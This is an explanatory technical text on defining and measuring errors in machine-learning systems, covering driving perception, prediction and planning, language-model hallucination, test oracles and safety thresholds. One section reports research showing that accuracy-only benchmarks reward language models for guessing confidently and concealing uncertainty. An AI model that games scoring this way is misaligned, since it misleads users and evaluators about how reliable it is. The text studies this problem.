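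### What wrong labels do to a measured error rate

The effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier with two classes, such as "person" and "no person". Let e be the share of images that the classifier gets wrong and q the share of labels that are wrong, and assume that the two kinds of mistake are independent. A tester records an error whenever the output differs from the label. This happens if the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or if the classifier is right and the label is wrong. When both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes, and the tester notices nothing. The measured error rate is therefore

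m = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

Suppose the classifier is wrong for 1% of images and 3.3% of the labels are wrong, which is close to the experts' figure for KITTI's classes. Then

m = 0.01 × 0.967 + 0.99 × 0.033 ≈ 0.042

Among 10,000 test images, the tester would record about 423 errors. About 327 of these (77%) would be correct outputs compared against a wrong label, and 97 would be mistakes by the classifier. The tester would miss another three mistakes because the wrong output matched a wrong label. A perfect classifier would agree with only 96.7% of the labels, so it would fail a requirement of 97% agreement.

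A tester who knows q can calculate the true error rate by rearranging the formula:

e = (m − q) / (1 − 2q)

But this works only if the tester knows the label error rate, q, precisely. With the same measured rate of 4.2%, a label error rate of 2.8% would imply that the classifier is wrong for 1.5% of images, and a label error rate of 3.8% would imply 0.5%. An uncertainty of plus or minus half a percentage point in q therefore changes the estimate by a factor of three. The experts' margin for KITTI was several times larger.

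Comparisons between classifiers are more reliable. If a second classifier is wrong for 2% of images, its measured error rate is 5.2%, so a tester would still rank the two correctly. However, its measured rate is only 22% higher than the first classifier's, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

All of this assumes independence, which is doubtful if the same annotators labelled the training and test images. A classifier trained on their labels may learn to repeat their mistakes. If all 100 of the classifier's mistakes repeated the annotators', none would count as errors, and the measured rate would drop from 4.2% to 2.3%. A classifier that reproduced exactly the annotators' mistakes would have a measured error rate of zero and a true one of 3.3%. RT-DETR's high score on the original KITTI labels probably has a similar explanation, although the formula doesn't apply to detectors, which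 can also miss objects or put boxes in the wrong place.

Testers can reduce the problem by having other people label the test data. In Hawkins' example, people who took no part in developing the model create the dataset for its final verification. Separate teams are less likely to have the same labelling habits, but if both work from the same labelling guide, they will still share its mistakes.

### When the input does not settle the answer

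Even with perfect labels and unlimited training data, a model can be wrong because its input doesn't contain enough information. At dusk, a man and a wooden post 100 metres away may appear as the same few dark pixels. Whatever the model outputs for those pixels, it will be wrong in some of the scenes that produce them.

Write P(y | x) for the probability that the true answer is y when the input is x. The best possible model always chooses the most probable answer, and it is wrong whenever the truth is something else. Its error rate is the irreducible error:

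R* = Σₓ P(x) · (1 − max_y P(y | x))

The table gives an invented example, in which a model has to decide whether a small patch of an image shows a person.

| Patch | Share of all patches | Probability of a person | Best output | Contribution to R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a person | 30% | 100% | Person | 0 |
| Clear view without a person | 60% | 0% | No person | 0 |
| Distant dark blob | 8% | 30% | No person | 0.08 × 30% = 2.4% |
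| Glare from headlights | 2% | 50% | Either | 0.02 × 50% = 1.0% |

The irreducible error is 3.4%, the lowest error rate that any training method could achieve on these patches. A model with this error rate misses every person who appears as a dark blob, because most of these blobs are something else. A designer who considers missing a person worse than slowing down for a post would have the model report a person for every dark blob and accept a higher error rate.

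Braband and Schäbe's classifier, which sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number, also has an irreducible error. They assume that the numbers in each group follow a normal distribution, and first derive the error probabilities for the case where the developers know both distributions exactly. For example, if the left group centres on 0 and the right group on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups are equally common, the best boundary is at 1. A model that learned this boundary perfectly would still misclassify about 16% of each group. Elsewhere in the paper, they suppose that a "true" function separates the classes and that a learning algorithm approximates it. No such function exists in this example, because the groups overlap.

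An error is irreducible only relative to the information the model receives. Suppose engineers add a thermal camera, and in every 100 dark blobs it shows warmth for 27 of the 30 that are people and 7 of the 70 that are other objects. If the model now reports a person whenever a blob is warm, it is wrong for 10 blobs in 100 instead of 30. The irreducible error falls from 3.4% to 1.8%, even if the camera doesn't help with the patches with glare.

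Engineers can't measure P(y | x) directly, because a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice. Disagreement among annotators gives an unreliable estimate. If 30% of them see a person in a dark blob, perhaps 30% of such blobs are people, but annotators can also disagree about a word when the image is clear, as with the wheelbarrow. They can also be unanimous and wrong, for instance when a parked van hides someone completely. A model might even detect a faint pattern that people overlook, in which case their disagreement would overstate the irreducible error.

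Labels can also contain information that the model never receives. The guide for *Mixed Signals* allows annotators to base an object's size on lidar points from elsewhere in the recording. An annotator of the dusk scene could play the video forward until the car was close enough to recognize the blob as a man, then label him in the earlier frames. Those labels would be true, but no model could reliably match them from the earlier frames alone.

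Suppose the "theoretically correct value" means the best answer anyone could give from the same pixels. If that answer turns out to be false, it is an error against the truth, but arguably not against the theoretically correct value. The theoretically correct value is the fairer reference for judging the trained model, because no model can meet a requirement that forbids such errors.

The answer also depends on what we count as the element. If it is the trained model alone, its input was the image, and it did as well as possible with that image. If it is the camera and the model together, its input was the scene, which, unlike the image, determined the correct output, and a sharper camera might have captured the missing detail. An engineer can then reasonably say that the detection system made an error but the model did not.

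Hawkins' example includes a practical way to tell whether a model is inadequate or its input lacks the necessary information. The team adds artificial fog to images of road signs and keeps the labels the same however thick the fog becomes. The chosen model reaches the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. Beyond that level, the team can't tell from the score alone whether the model is inadequate or the sign has become invisible. However, the team also has to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. If drivers can still see a sign that the model misses, better training may help. If they can't, the image may no longer contain enough information, and the engineers should consider adding another sensor or making the car drive more slowly in fog.

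## What is an error when there is no single correct output?

A pedestrian detector has a reference answer, even if annotators sometimes get it wrong, because either someone was in the road or nobody was. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that this holds only for perception. An automated car also has to predict what other road users will do and plan its own actions. Neither task has a ground truth, because the predicted future hasn't happened yet and several plans may be acceptable. Programs that write text raise the same difficulty, since most questions have more than one good answer.

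ISO defines an error by comparison with a true, specified or theoretically correct value. When there is no single correct output, engineers first have to find something that can serve as that value.

### Forecasts

Suppose an oncoming car could turn left across the automated car's path at a junction. The predictor gives a 70% probability that it will turn, but the car drives straight on. The forecast may still have been right, because if the probability was 70%, about three in ten such cars would drive straight on. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore expect a prediction to reflect the distribution of possible futures. Testers can judge whether it does only over many forecasts.

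They can do this with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the car turns and 0 if it doesn't. The 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49 when the car drives on and 0.3² = 0.09 when it turns. The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The same forecast gets −ln 0.3 = 1.20 when the car drives on and −ln 0.7 = 0.36 when it turns.

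Both rules are proper, which means a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the real probability. The table shows the average penalties if 70% of cars in this situation turn. The table also includes a rule that isn't proper, the plain difference between forecast and outcome.

| Stated probability of a turn | Plain difference | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
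| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Developers who trained a predictor to minimise the plain difference would get one that claims to be certain of a turn.

Testers can also check whether a predictor is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the cars it gives a 70% chance of turning do turn. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 300 of 1,000 cars turn at a junction, a predictor that gives every car a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, although it ignores their indicators. Its average Brier score is 0.21. Suppose 300 of the cars have an indicator on, and 270 of these turn, along with 30 of the other 700. A predictor that gives the first group a 90% chance and the second 4% has a better average score, about 0.06.

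One of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's examples of a prediction error is ruling out a turn by another vehicle when a turn is plausible. This is an error even if the vehicle never turns. Suppose 5% of vans in some situation turn across the car's path, and the predictor gives this a probability of zero. In 95 encounters out of 100, the van drives on and the predictor gets a perfect score, better than one that gave a turn a 5% probability. But its forecast is inconsistent with the evidence in all 100 encounters, and each time it gives the planner no reason to slow down. Uber's software in Tempe had a permanent error of this kind, because it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

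Whether a test reveals the omission depends on the scoring rule. Over the 100 encounters, the average Brier score is 0.050 for the predictor that rules out a turn and 0.0475 for the one that says 5%, a difference that testers could easily overlook. The average logarithmic scores are infinite and 0.20, so testers who worry about rare, dangerous manoeuvres have a good reason to use the logarithmic score. However, nobody can observe the 5% for a particular van, so testers have to estimate it from other encounters and decide which ones are similar enough to count.

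### Plans

For planning, Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest judging actions by their quality or by how far they deviate from a desired policy, which describes what the car should do in each situation. If the policy is to brake for a stationary vehicle ahead, engineers can list the deviations with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". The car might not brake at all, brake too hard or brake too gently.

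Recordings of human drivers are an obvious source for the policy, but good drivers don't all do the same thing. Suppose there is a crate in the middle of a wide lane. Half of the recorded drivers passed it 1.5 metres to the left of the lane's centre and half 1.5 metres to the right. A plan to pass on the left matches half of the recordings exactly and is 3 metres away from the rest, so its average squared deviation is 4.5. Driving straight into the crate is the best plan by this measure, because it is 1.5 metres away from every recording and its average squared deviation is 2.25.

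Testers can avoid this result by comparing each plan with the nearest acceptable one, but then somebody has to decide which plans are acceptable. They can also check plans against rules, such as stopping at red lights and keeping 1.5 metres away from cyclists. If a plan breaks a rule, a tester can call it wrong without knowing which plan would have been best.

Many bad plans break no rule. A car that waits all day behind a parked lorry breaks neither of those two rules. Rules can also conflict. If the lorry is parked beside a solid white line, the car has to cross the line to pass it. Waymo's explanation for driving past school buses involved a similar conflict between two duties. Whether a plan is an error then depends on which rule the designers ranked higher, and if they never ranked them, the specification doesn't settle the question.

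### Driving without intermediate outputs

In end-to-end driving, developers train a single model to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. The model may not produce a list of pedestrians or a forecast of where they will go, in which case testers can judge only the final path or commands, for which there is no ground truth.

Testers lose most of their evidence about perception when they can judge an end-to-end driving model only by its plans. Suppose a set of recordings contains 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of whom are close enough to the car's path to affect its plan. A separate detector that misses 2% of pedestrians gives testers about 200 misses to study. An end-to-end model that misses pedestrians at the same rate produces about four bad plans, and the other 196 misses don't show up in its plans. Many of those would have mattered if the pedestrian had been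 a few metres closer to the car.

The four bad plans are also hard to diagnose. The model may have failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted that she would stop at the kerb, or detected her and predicted her path correctly but still braked too late. In Tempe, investigators could tell such explanations apart only because Uber's system had recorded each classification and predicted path.

Developers can train the model to produce a list of pedestrians as well. Testers can score that list, but a correct list doesn't prove that the model uses the same information to steer.

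An end-to-end driving model has the advantage of fewer outputs to check. Nobody has to decide whether a man with a wheelbarrow counts as "walking", or whether "bicycle" was a wrong answer for a woman pushing one, because what matters is whether the car avoids them. This removes some disputes about errors, but it also removes records that would have helped to explain a crash.

### Competing definitions for generated text

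A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, class semantically incorrect text as a failure. They define failure much as Avižienis and colleagues do, and list flaws in the algorithm, the model's design and the data among the possible faults. The classification is reasonable, but testers can apply it only if they know what correct text would be.

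Researchers disagree about which language model outputs count as "hallucinations". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word's meaning changed. In machine translation, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the original. In work on summaries, it became any content that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Many researchers now use the word for any fluent statement that is factually wrong.

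An output can be an error under one of these definitions but not under another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true but contradicts the passage.

Suppose a car maker states in a notice that emergency braking is standard on every model and works at up to 60 km/h. The 60 is a misprint for 80. The braking system uses a camera, which the notice doesn't mention. A user asks a language model to summarise the notice in one sentence.

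| Output | Contradicts the source | Adds unsupported content | False | Departs from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works at up to 60 km/h | No | No | Yes | No |
| It works at up to 80 km/h | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It is standard and uses a camera | No | Yes | No | No |
| Three sentences, each stating that it is standard | No | No | No | Yes |

Every output is an error under at least one definition, and none is an error under all four.

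Research published in 2026 does not agree on what counts as a hallucination, so a 40% reduction in hallucinations would mean something different in each of the following works. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts hallucinations into conflicts with world knowledge and departures from the user's input. *HalluScore* (2026), a set of test questions, defines a hallucination as an unsupported claim about the real world and calls any other incorrect output an "error", but its labelling criteria also count an answer that misinterprets the question as a hallucination. In one test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), models get 100 questions and no supporting evidence. Every answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one, because the model should have declined to answer. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework that defines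 truth only by the documents themselves, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia.

Liu and colleagues leave the choice between the definitions open. They ask anyone who tests for hallucinations to state what the reference is, how much of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. Testers can then mark each claim in the output as true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The answer about Sherlock Holmes is a hallucination if the passage overrides outside knowledge, but not if the real world overrides the passage.

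Liu and colleagues also separate hallucinations from other errors. In one example, a model operating a web page tries to click "Submit" when the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. This is a hallucination because the output implies something false about the page. If the model had described the buttons correctly and then clicked "Cancel", it would have made a planning error. Under this proposal, testers still have to use judgement to split a text into claims. The reference is also limited, for instance to one version of Wikipedia, and they accept that testers then measure consistency with that reference instead of absolute truth.

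The hardest cases are claims that nobody can check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues note that a hallucination may not be an error if factual sources neither support nor contradict it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), however, classifies claims that no available source can verify as fabrications.

Suppose a model writes that a minor seventeenth-century poet disliked cheese. No record of his tastes survives, so nobody can show that the statement differs from the true value. But if the developers required every statement to have a source, it departs from the specified value, whether or not it is true. The two positions are compatible once the requirement is clear. Such a requirement is necessary for a program that summarises medical records but not for one that helps novelists.

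### Why language models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model can produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. In the first stage of training, developers use the logarithmic score to fit the model to a huge collection of text, so that it learns to assign realistic probabilities to what comes next in a text. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but the model can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a widely used model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

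Their mathematical argument turns the language model into a classifier. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The researchers imagine testing it on a mixture in which half of the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen falsehoods. If err_c is the share it misclassifies, the share of the model's own statements that are wrong satisfies

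err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could plausibly make, and δ measures how badly calibrated it is. For birthdays the second term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Training with the logarithmic score tends to make δ small. When both terms are small, a model whose classifier misjudges 10% of such statements would produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

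For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers derive a simpler estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once indicates how many similar facts the text leaves out. The result applies to a simplified setting and to models that have had only the first stage of training. It doesn't make falsehoods inevitable, because a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never state one.

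Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests undermine the later training meant to reduce falsehoods. These tests typically award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. This scoring rewards a model for not reporting its uncertainty, as does scoring a forecast by its plain difference from the outcome.

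The proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and tell the model so in the question. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline.

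In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and declines if its answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered the share of questions answered correctly, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty, models with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty level. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, and would have scored higher by declining every question.

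These results explain why a model produces falsehoods, but they don't define what counts as one. The researchers avoid what they call "definitional tangles" by assuming that the possible outputs are already divided into valid ones and errors. They concede in the 2025 paper that some errors don't fit this scheme. For example, if a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong, but nobody could tell from the question and answer alone.

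Oliveira and colleagues cite that paper for the view that a hallucination may not be an error if the training data contained the same mistake, but the paper lists mistakes in the training data as a source of errors. It also mentions a narrower definition of hallucination, as content without a basis in the training data or the prompt. A falsehood copied from the training data would not be a hallucination under that definition, but it would still be false.

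Liu and colleagues point out that declining to answer is a limited remedy. A model that can't find the right button may avoid a false statement by saying so, but the user's payment still doesn't go through.

### Testing without a reference answer

A test oracle is an independent means of telling whether a program's output is right. In the example of the swapped coordinates, the oracle was a dummy at a known position. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), a set of guidelines for testing AI-based systems, calls the lack of a test oracle the main challenge. If testers can't determine the expected result, they can't tell whether a test has passed.

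ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) requires separate tests for the data and the trained model. Where labels exist, they can serve as an oracle, but according to a note to the definition of ground truth, they need not match the real-world value. A separate part of the series covers systems that answer written prompts with text.

Even a list of correct answers is an imperfect oracle for text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a valid answer can fail an exact-wording test because it is missing from the list. People can judge free text more flexibly, but Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how well an answer was written.

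Liu and colleagues prefer artificial settings in which a computer can determine the truth. If a model's description of a chess position includes the claim that White can capture the queen in one move, a program can check that claim against the board. Such a check provides a real oracle, but only in chess and other small domains with complete rules.

Elsewhere, testers can write rules that any acceptable output must satisfy, without saying which output is best. For example, a predictor's probabilities for all possible manoeuvres must add up to 1, and every figure in a summary must appear in the source. These rules are easy to check, but a wrong answer can easily satisfy them. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. The model's summary states that the company exceeded expectations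 with revenue of $2.1 billion. The summary passes the rule about figures because its only figure appears in the article.

Metamorphic testing, one of the methods in the 2020 guidelines, compares outputs for related inputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for any input, only how the outputs should be related. Hawkins' fog test uses a similar idea, since the right label for a road sign doesn't change as the fog thickens.

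The predictor at the junction gives an oncoming silver car a 20% chance of turning left. Nobody knows whether 20% is right, but a tester can edit the scene and run the predictor again.

| Change to the scene | Required relation | New probability of a left turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left indicator switched on | Must not fall | 64% | Pass |
| Silver car painted red | Must stay within 2 points | 21% | Pass |
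| Silver car painted yellow | Must stay within 2 points | 6% | Fail |

The last test reveals an error, because a car's color doesn't affect where its driver is going. Perhaps most yellow vehicles in the training data were buses on a route that went straight ahead. The developers add examples of yellow cars turning, retrain the predictor and get 20% for yellow cars too.

The relations can be wrong. A tester might require that mirroring the scene swap the predicted probabilities of left and right turns. But mirroring also puts traffic on the other side of the road, so a predictor trained in only one country could reasonably give different probabilities. A failed test would then be stronger evidence of a flaw in the relation than of an error in the predictor.

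Suppose that 40% of cars in the original scene turn left. The retrained predictor's figure of 20% is half the true rate, so the planner takes more risk than its designers intended. The predictor still passes every check because it is wrong in a consistent way. Its probabilities add up to 1, the indicator raises the figure and the colour no longer changes it. To find the error, testers would have to watch many similar cars and count how many turn left. They can check a forecast this way, but not a plan that the car never carried out, because recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to it.

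## When does a wrong output become a safety problem?

The detector would have to miss the man in the poncho in many images for the car to hit him, although in the earlier examples one list of detections with a person missing was enough to cause a collision. The camera delivers thirty images a second, and at 50 km/h the car moves less than half a metre between two of them. If the detector leaves the man off one list and includes him in the next, the car brakes a thirtieth of a second late.

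A single wrong output is therefore seldom a failure of the system. Engineers allow for this by writing requirements as rates, such as the maximum share of images in which the detector may miss a person. But the danger also depends on when the misses happen, which a rate doesn't show.

### From missed signs to missed frames

In Hawkins' road sign detector example, engineers derive the acceptable miss rate from a limit for the whole car. They decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, then divide by the number it will encounter in that distance. If the car may miss one sign and encounters 200, the acceptable miss rate is 0.5%.

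The detector gives an output for every video frame, however, and each sign appears in many frames. Engineers therefore also consider how often the camera delivers a frame, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how far from the sign it must start braking. Hawkins ends up with three requirements for the detector:

- It must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
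- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Suppose the car approaches a sign at a steady 50 km/h and the camera delivers 10 frames a second. The car covers the 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, so the detector gets about 57 frames. If it misses 5% of them, it may miss about three frames per sign. Three scattered misses do no harm. But a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in all of its frames also averages 95%. Over 1,000 miles it would miss ten signs, ten times as many as the engineers meant to allow.

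The requirement doesn't specify whether the 95% applies to all frames together or to each sign separately. Applying it to each sign would rule out the detector that misses one sign in twenty completely, but it would be too strict in other cases. It would allow only two missed frames per sign, because three out of 57 is 5.3%. A detector with an independent 5% chance of missing each frame would exceed the limit at about 55% of signs, although hardly any of its misses would matter.

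### Misses that come in runs

As with the "No Entry" signs at the airport, a miss in one frame usually makes a miss in the next more likely. The effect of this dependence is easy to calculate in a simple model. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop. If the detector misses the first 23 frames, the car is already too close to stop gently. Let r be the probability that the detector, having missed a sign in one frame, misses it in the next as well. If it misses 5% of frames overall, the probability that it misses the first 23 is

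0.05 × r²²

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Signs detected too late | Late detections per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent misses) | About 1 in 10³⁰ | Practically none |
| 50% | About 1 in 84 million | Practically none |
| 90% | About 1 in 200 | 1 |
| 98% | About 1 in 31 | 6 |
| 100% | 1 in 20 | 10 |

Every detector in the table finds signs in 95% of frames, so a tester who reported only that figure could not tell the harmless detectors from the dangerous ones. The car may be able to make up for a late detection by braking harder, but hard braking makes a rear-end collision more likely.

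### False detections and wrong positions

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Hawkins probably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, which allows false detections in up to 1% of them. Read literally, the requirement limits the probability of a false detection to 99%, so a detector that falsely reported signs in 90% of frames would comply. The 99% could also refer to the detector's confidence score. The detector could then report any number of nonexistent signs, as long as none had a score above 0.99.

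Even the sensible reading allows many errors. At 10 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% means 360 false detections an hour on average. If they are independent, the car can filter out nearly all of them by waiting for three detections in a row. It would then react to an imaginary sign about once in 28 hours, and it would react to real signs only 0.2 seconds later, after another 2.8 metres. But the filter would fail if the false detections came from advertising boards that the detector mistook for stop signs in 40 consecutive frames each. At the same 1% rate, the detector would mistake nine boards an hour for stop signs, and the car might brake for each one.

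The position requirement doesn't specify an allowed error rate. Taken literally, it would be violated by a single detection 1.3 metres out of place, even though the first requirement allows the detector to miss or misplace signs in 5% of frames. A 1.3-metre error hardly affects braking from 80 metres away. Hawkins is more concerned about complicated junctions, where a car might obey a sign meant for another lane.

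To train and select a model, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is the average-precision score described earlier, averaged over the classes of sign and written as a fraction of 1. Better boxes can make up for missed signs in this score, so developers have to show that a model that reaches 0.90 also meets all three original requirements. That is difficult because shuffling the frames of a test recording would turn long runs of misses into scattered ones without changing the score.

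### Working backwards from a collision

Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe dangerous errors as sequences instead of rates. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds time to ISO 21448's causal chain. A hazardous error sequence is a series of errors in an element's output that makes the vehicle behave hazardously. Nobody can list all such sequences, so engineers describe a class of them with a hazardous error pattern, such as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". A hazardous behaviour pattern describes a class of hazardous vehicle behaviours, for example by how long the vehicle goes without braking.

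Their method for finding these patterns, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), starts from the collision. Engineers work out which vehicle behaviour would cause it, and then which errors in each component would cause that behaviour.

In their worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It should brake at a gentle 1 m/s² and stop 5 metres short, which takes 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. The car constantly recalculates how hard it has to brake. If v is its speed and d the distance to the vehicle ahead, the required braking is

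a = v² / (2(d − 5))

If the car briefly stops braking, a rises, and the car then brakes harder to compensate, up to its maximum of 8 m/s². As a worst case, Czarnecki and Kuwajima assume that the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during each interruption unless it is already at its top speed of 15 m/s.

The timing of the interruptions matters as well as their length. In one case, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to a collision at 6 m/s, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to a collision at the same speed. The researchers rely on a theorem, which they don't prove, that one interruption can always do more damage than several with the same total length, so they need to calculate only the worst single interruption for each length. The table shows the results with ISO 26262's severity classes for the people in the front seats. These classes run from S0 (no injuries)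 to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The shortest dangerous interruption, 1.97 seconds, contains 19 complete steps. Fewer than 19 steps without braking therefore can't cause a collision.

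The engineers then trace this pattern back through the software. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker, which combines successive detections, reports a clear road, so a collision requires the tracker to report a clear road in at least 19 steps. The tracker keeps tracking an object for several frames after the detector loses it, so it can compensate for the detector's misses but never adds misses of its own. The detector must therefore have missed the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames.

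Nineteen misses would not necessarily cause the collision, because the tracker would hide them if they were scattered. The limit is deliberately cautious but still more lenient than a 95% requirement. A detector that missed 12% of the frames in every approach would fail the 95% requirement but could never cause this collision. But a detector that missed 5% of frames on average would meet the requirement and could still have 19 misses in almost 40% of approaches.

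Errors in the size of an output can also be harmless. If the car always braked half as hard as its formula specified, it would overshoot its stopping point by less than 2 metres, within its 5-metre margin. The formula compensates for the weak braking because the braking it specifies increases as the car gets closer.

The backward analysis stops at the detector, because nobody can describe all the images in which a neural network would miss a car. Engineers have to test the detector in different conditions and estimate how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that engineers may not need to identify triggering conditions, although ISO 21448 calls for it. A miss may be due to the background or to image noise that nobody can describe, and knowing how often the pattern occurs is enough for a statistical safety argument. Engineers would still want to know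 the cause to improve the detector.

### Testing the limit in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their analysis by running WISE-ADS, a complete automated driving system that detects objects with lidar, in a detailed simulator. They first adjusted their model to the system's delays and braking. The model predicted that the car could fail to detect the stationary vehicle in 16 frames and still be safe, made up of 7 frames plus 9 more in which the tracker would hide the missed detection.

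They then deleted the detections of the vehicle in 23 to 27 consecutive frames, when the model predicted the greatest danger, and simulated each case 100 times. With 23 missing frames, the car never hit the vehicle. With 24, it hit the vehicle in 17% of runs, and with 27, in all of them. A normal approach took no more than 56 frames, so the detector could miss the vehicle in about 41% of them without causing a collision.

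The model was too pessimistic mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the interruptions than the researchers had assumed. In a safety analysis, it is better to err on the side of pessimism. However, in their example safety argument, the researchers give up this safety margin by using the simulator's limit of 24 misses in 56 frames instead of the model's stricter one. A hundred runs without a collision are weak evidence, since they are consistent with a collision probability of up to about 3%.

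The researchers created the misses by deleting detections, so the experiment can't show how often a real detector would miss 24 of 56 frames. Somebody would have to measure that on the road or in recordings. The method also requires components whose outputs people can interpret, so it doesn't suit the end-to-end driving models discussed earlier.

### Accurate but unsafe

ISO/PAS 8800 classifies errors by their impact on safety. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) proposed their own classification, which separates the size of an error from its danger. They measure an error as the distance between a component's output and a reference value, either the ground truth or the best value under the training objective. They contrast this with the definition used by Avižienis and colleagues, which they interpret as a departure from what the system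 is required to do.

An error can be compared with three limits: the accuracy limit, the requirement and the safety threshold. An output is accurate if its error is within the accuracy limit. If the error exceeds that limit but the output still meets the requirement, the output is inaccurate but acceptable in operation. If the output doesn't meet the requirement, it has failed. Engineers derive the safety threshold separately, from what the whole system can tolerate.

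Suppose a lane-keeping system estimates the distance to the edge of the lane. Its accuracy limit is 5 cm, and its requirement allows errors of up to 20 cm. In a wide lane, errors of up to 30 cm are safe, but next to a roadworks barrier the largest safe error is 10 cm.

| Error | Compared with the accuracy limit and the requirement | Wide lane | Next to the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | Accurate | Safe | Safe |
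| 15 cm | Inaccurate but acceptable | Safe | Unsafe |
| 25 cm | Failed | Safe | Unsafe |

The output with a 15 cm error meets its requirement but can still put the car into the barrier. If it does, the requirement was too lenient for that road. The output that fails its requirement harms nobody in the wide lane.

Smith and colleagues describe four ways a component's output can contribute to a hazard, which they call hazard contribution modes. A hazardous output can be accurate or erroneous, and either kind can be expected or unexpected, depending on whether it is consistent with what developers saw when they validated the model.

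An accurate output can be hazardous if, for example, a lane-keeping system correctly measures the distance to a line that road workers have painted over. Smith and colleagues class this output as expected and accurate. Its accuracy depends on the reference, however, because the same number is badly wrong as the distance to the edge of the real lane. Their example of an unexpected but accurate output is a drone that has learned to bank left to avoid collisions. Banking left is often the best manoeuvre according to the drone's training objective, but the rules of the air require two aircraft that meet head-on to bank right.

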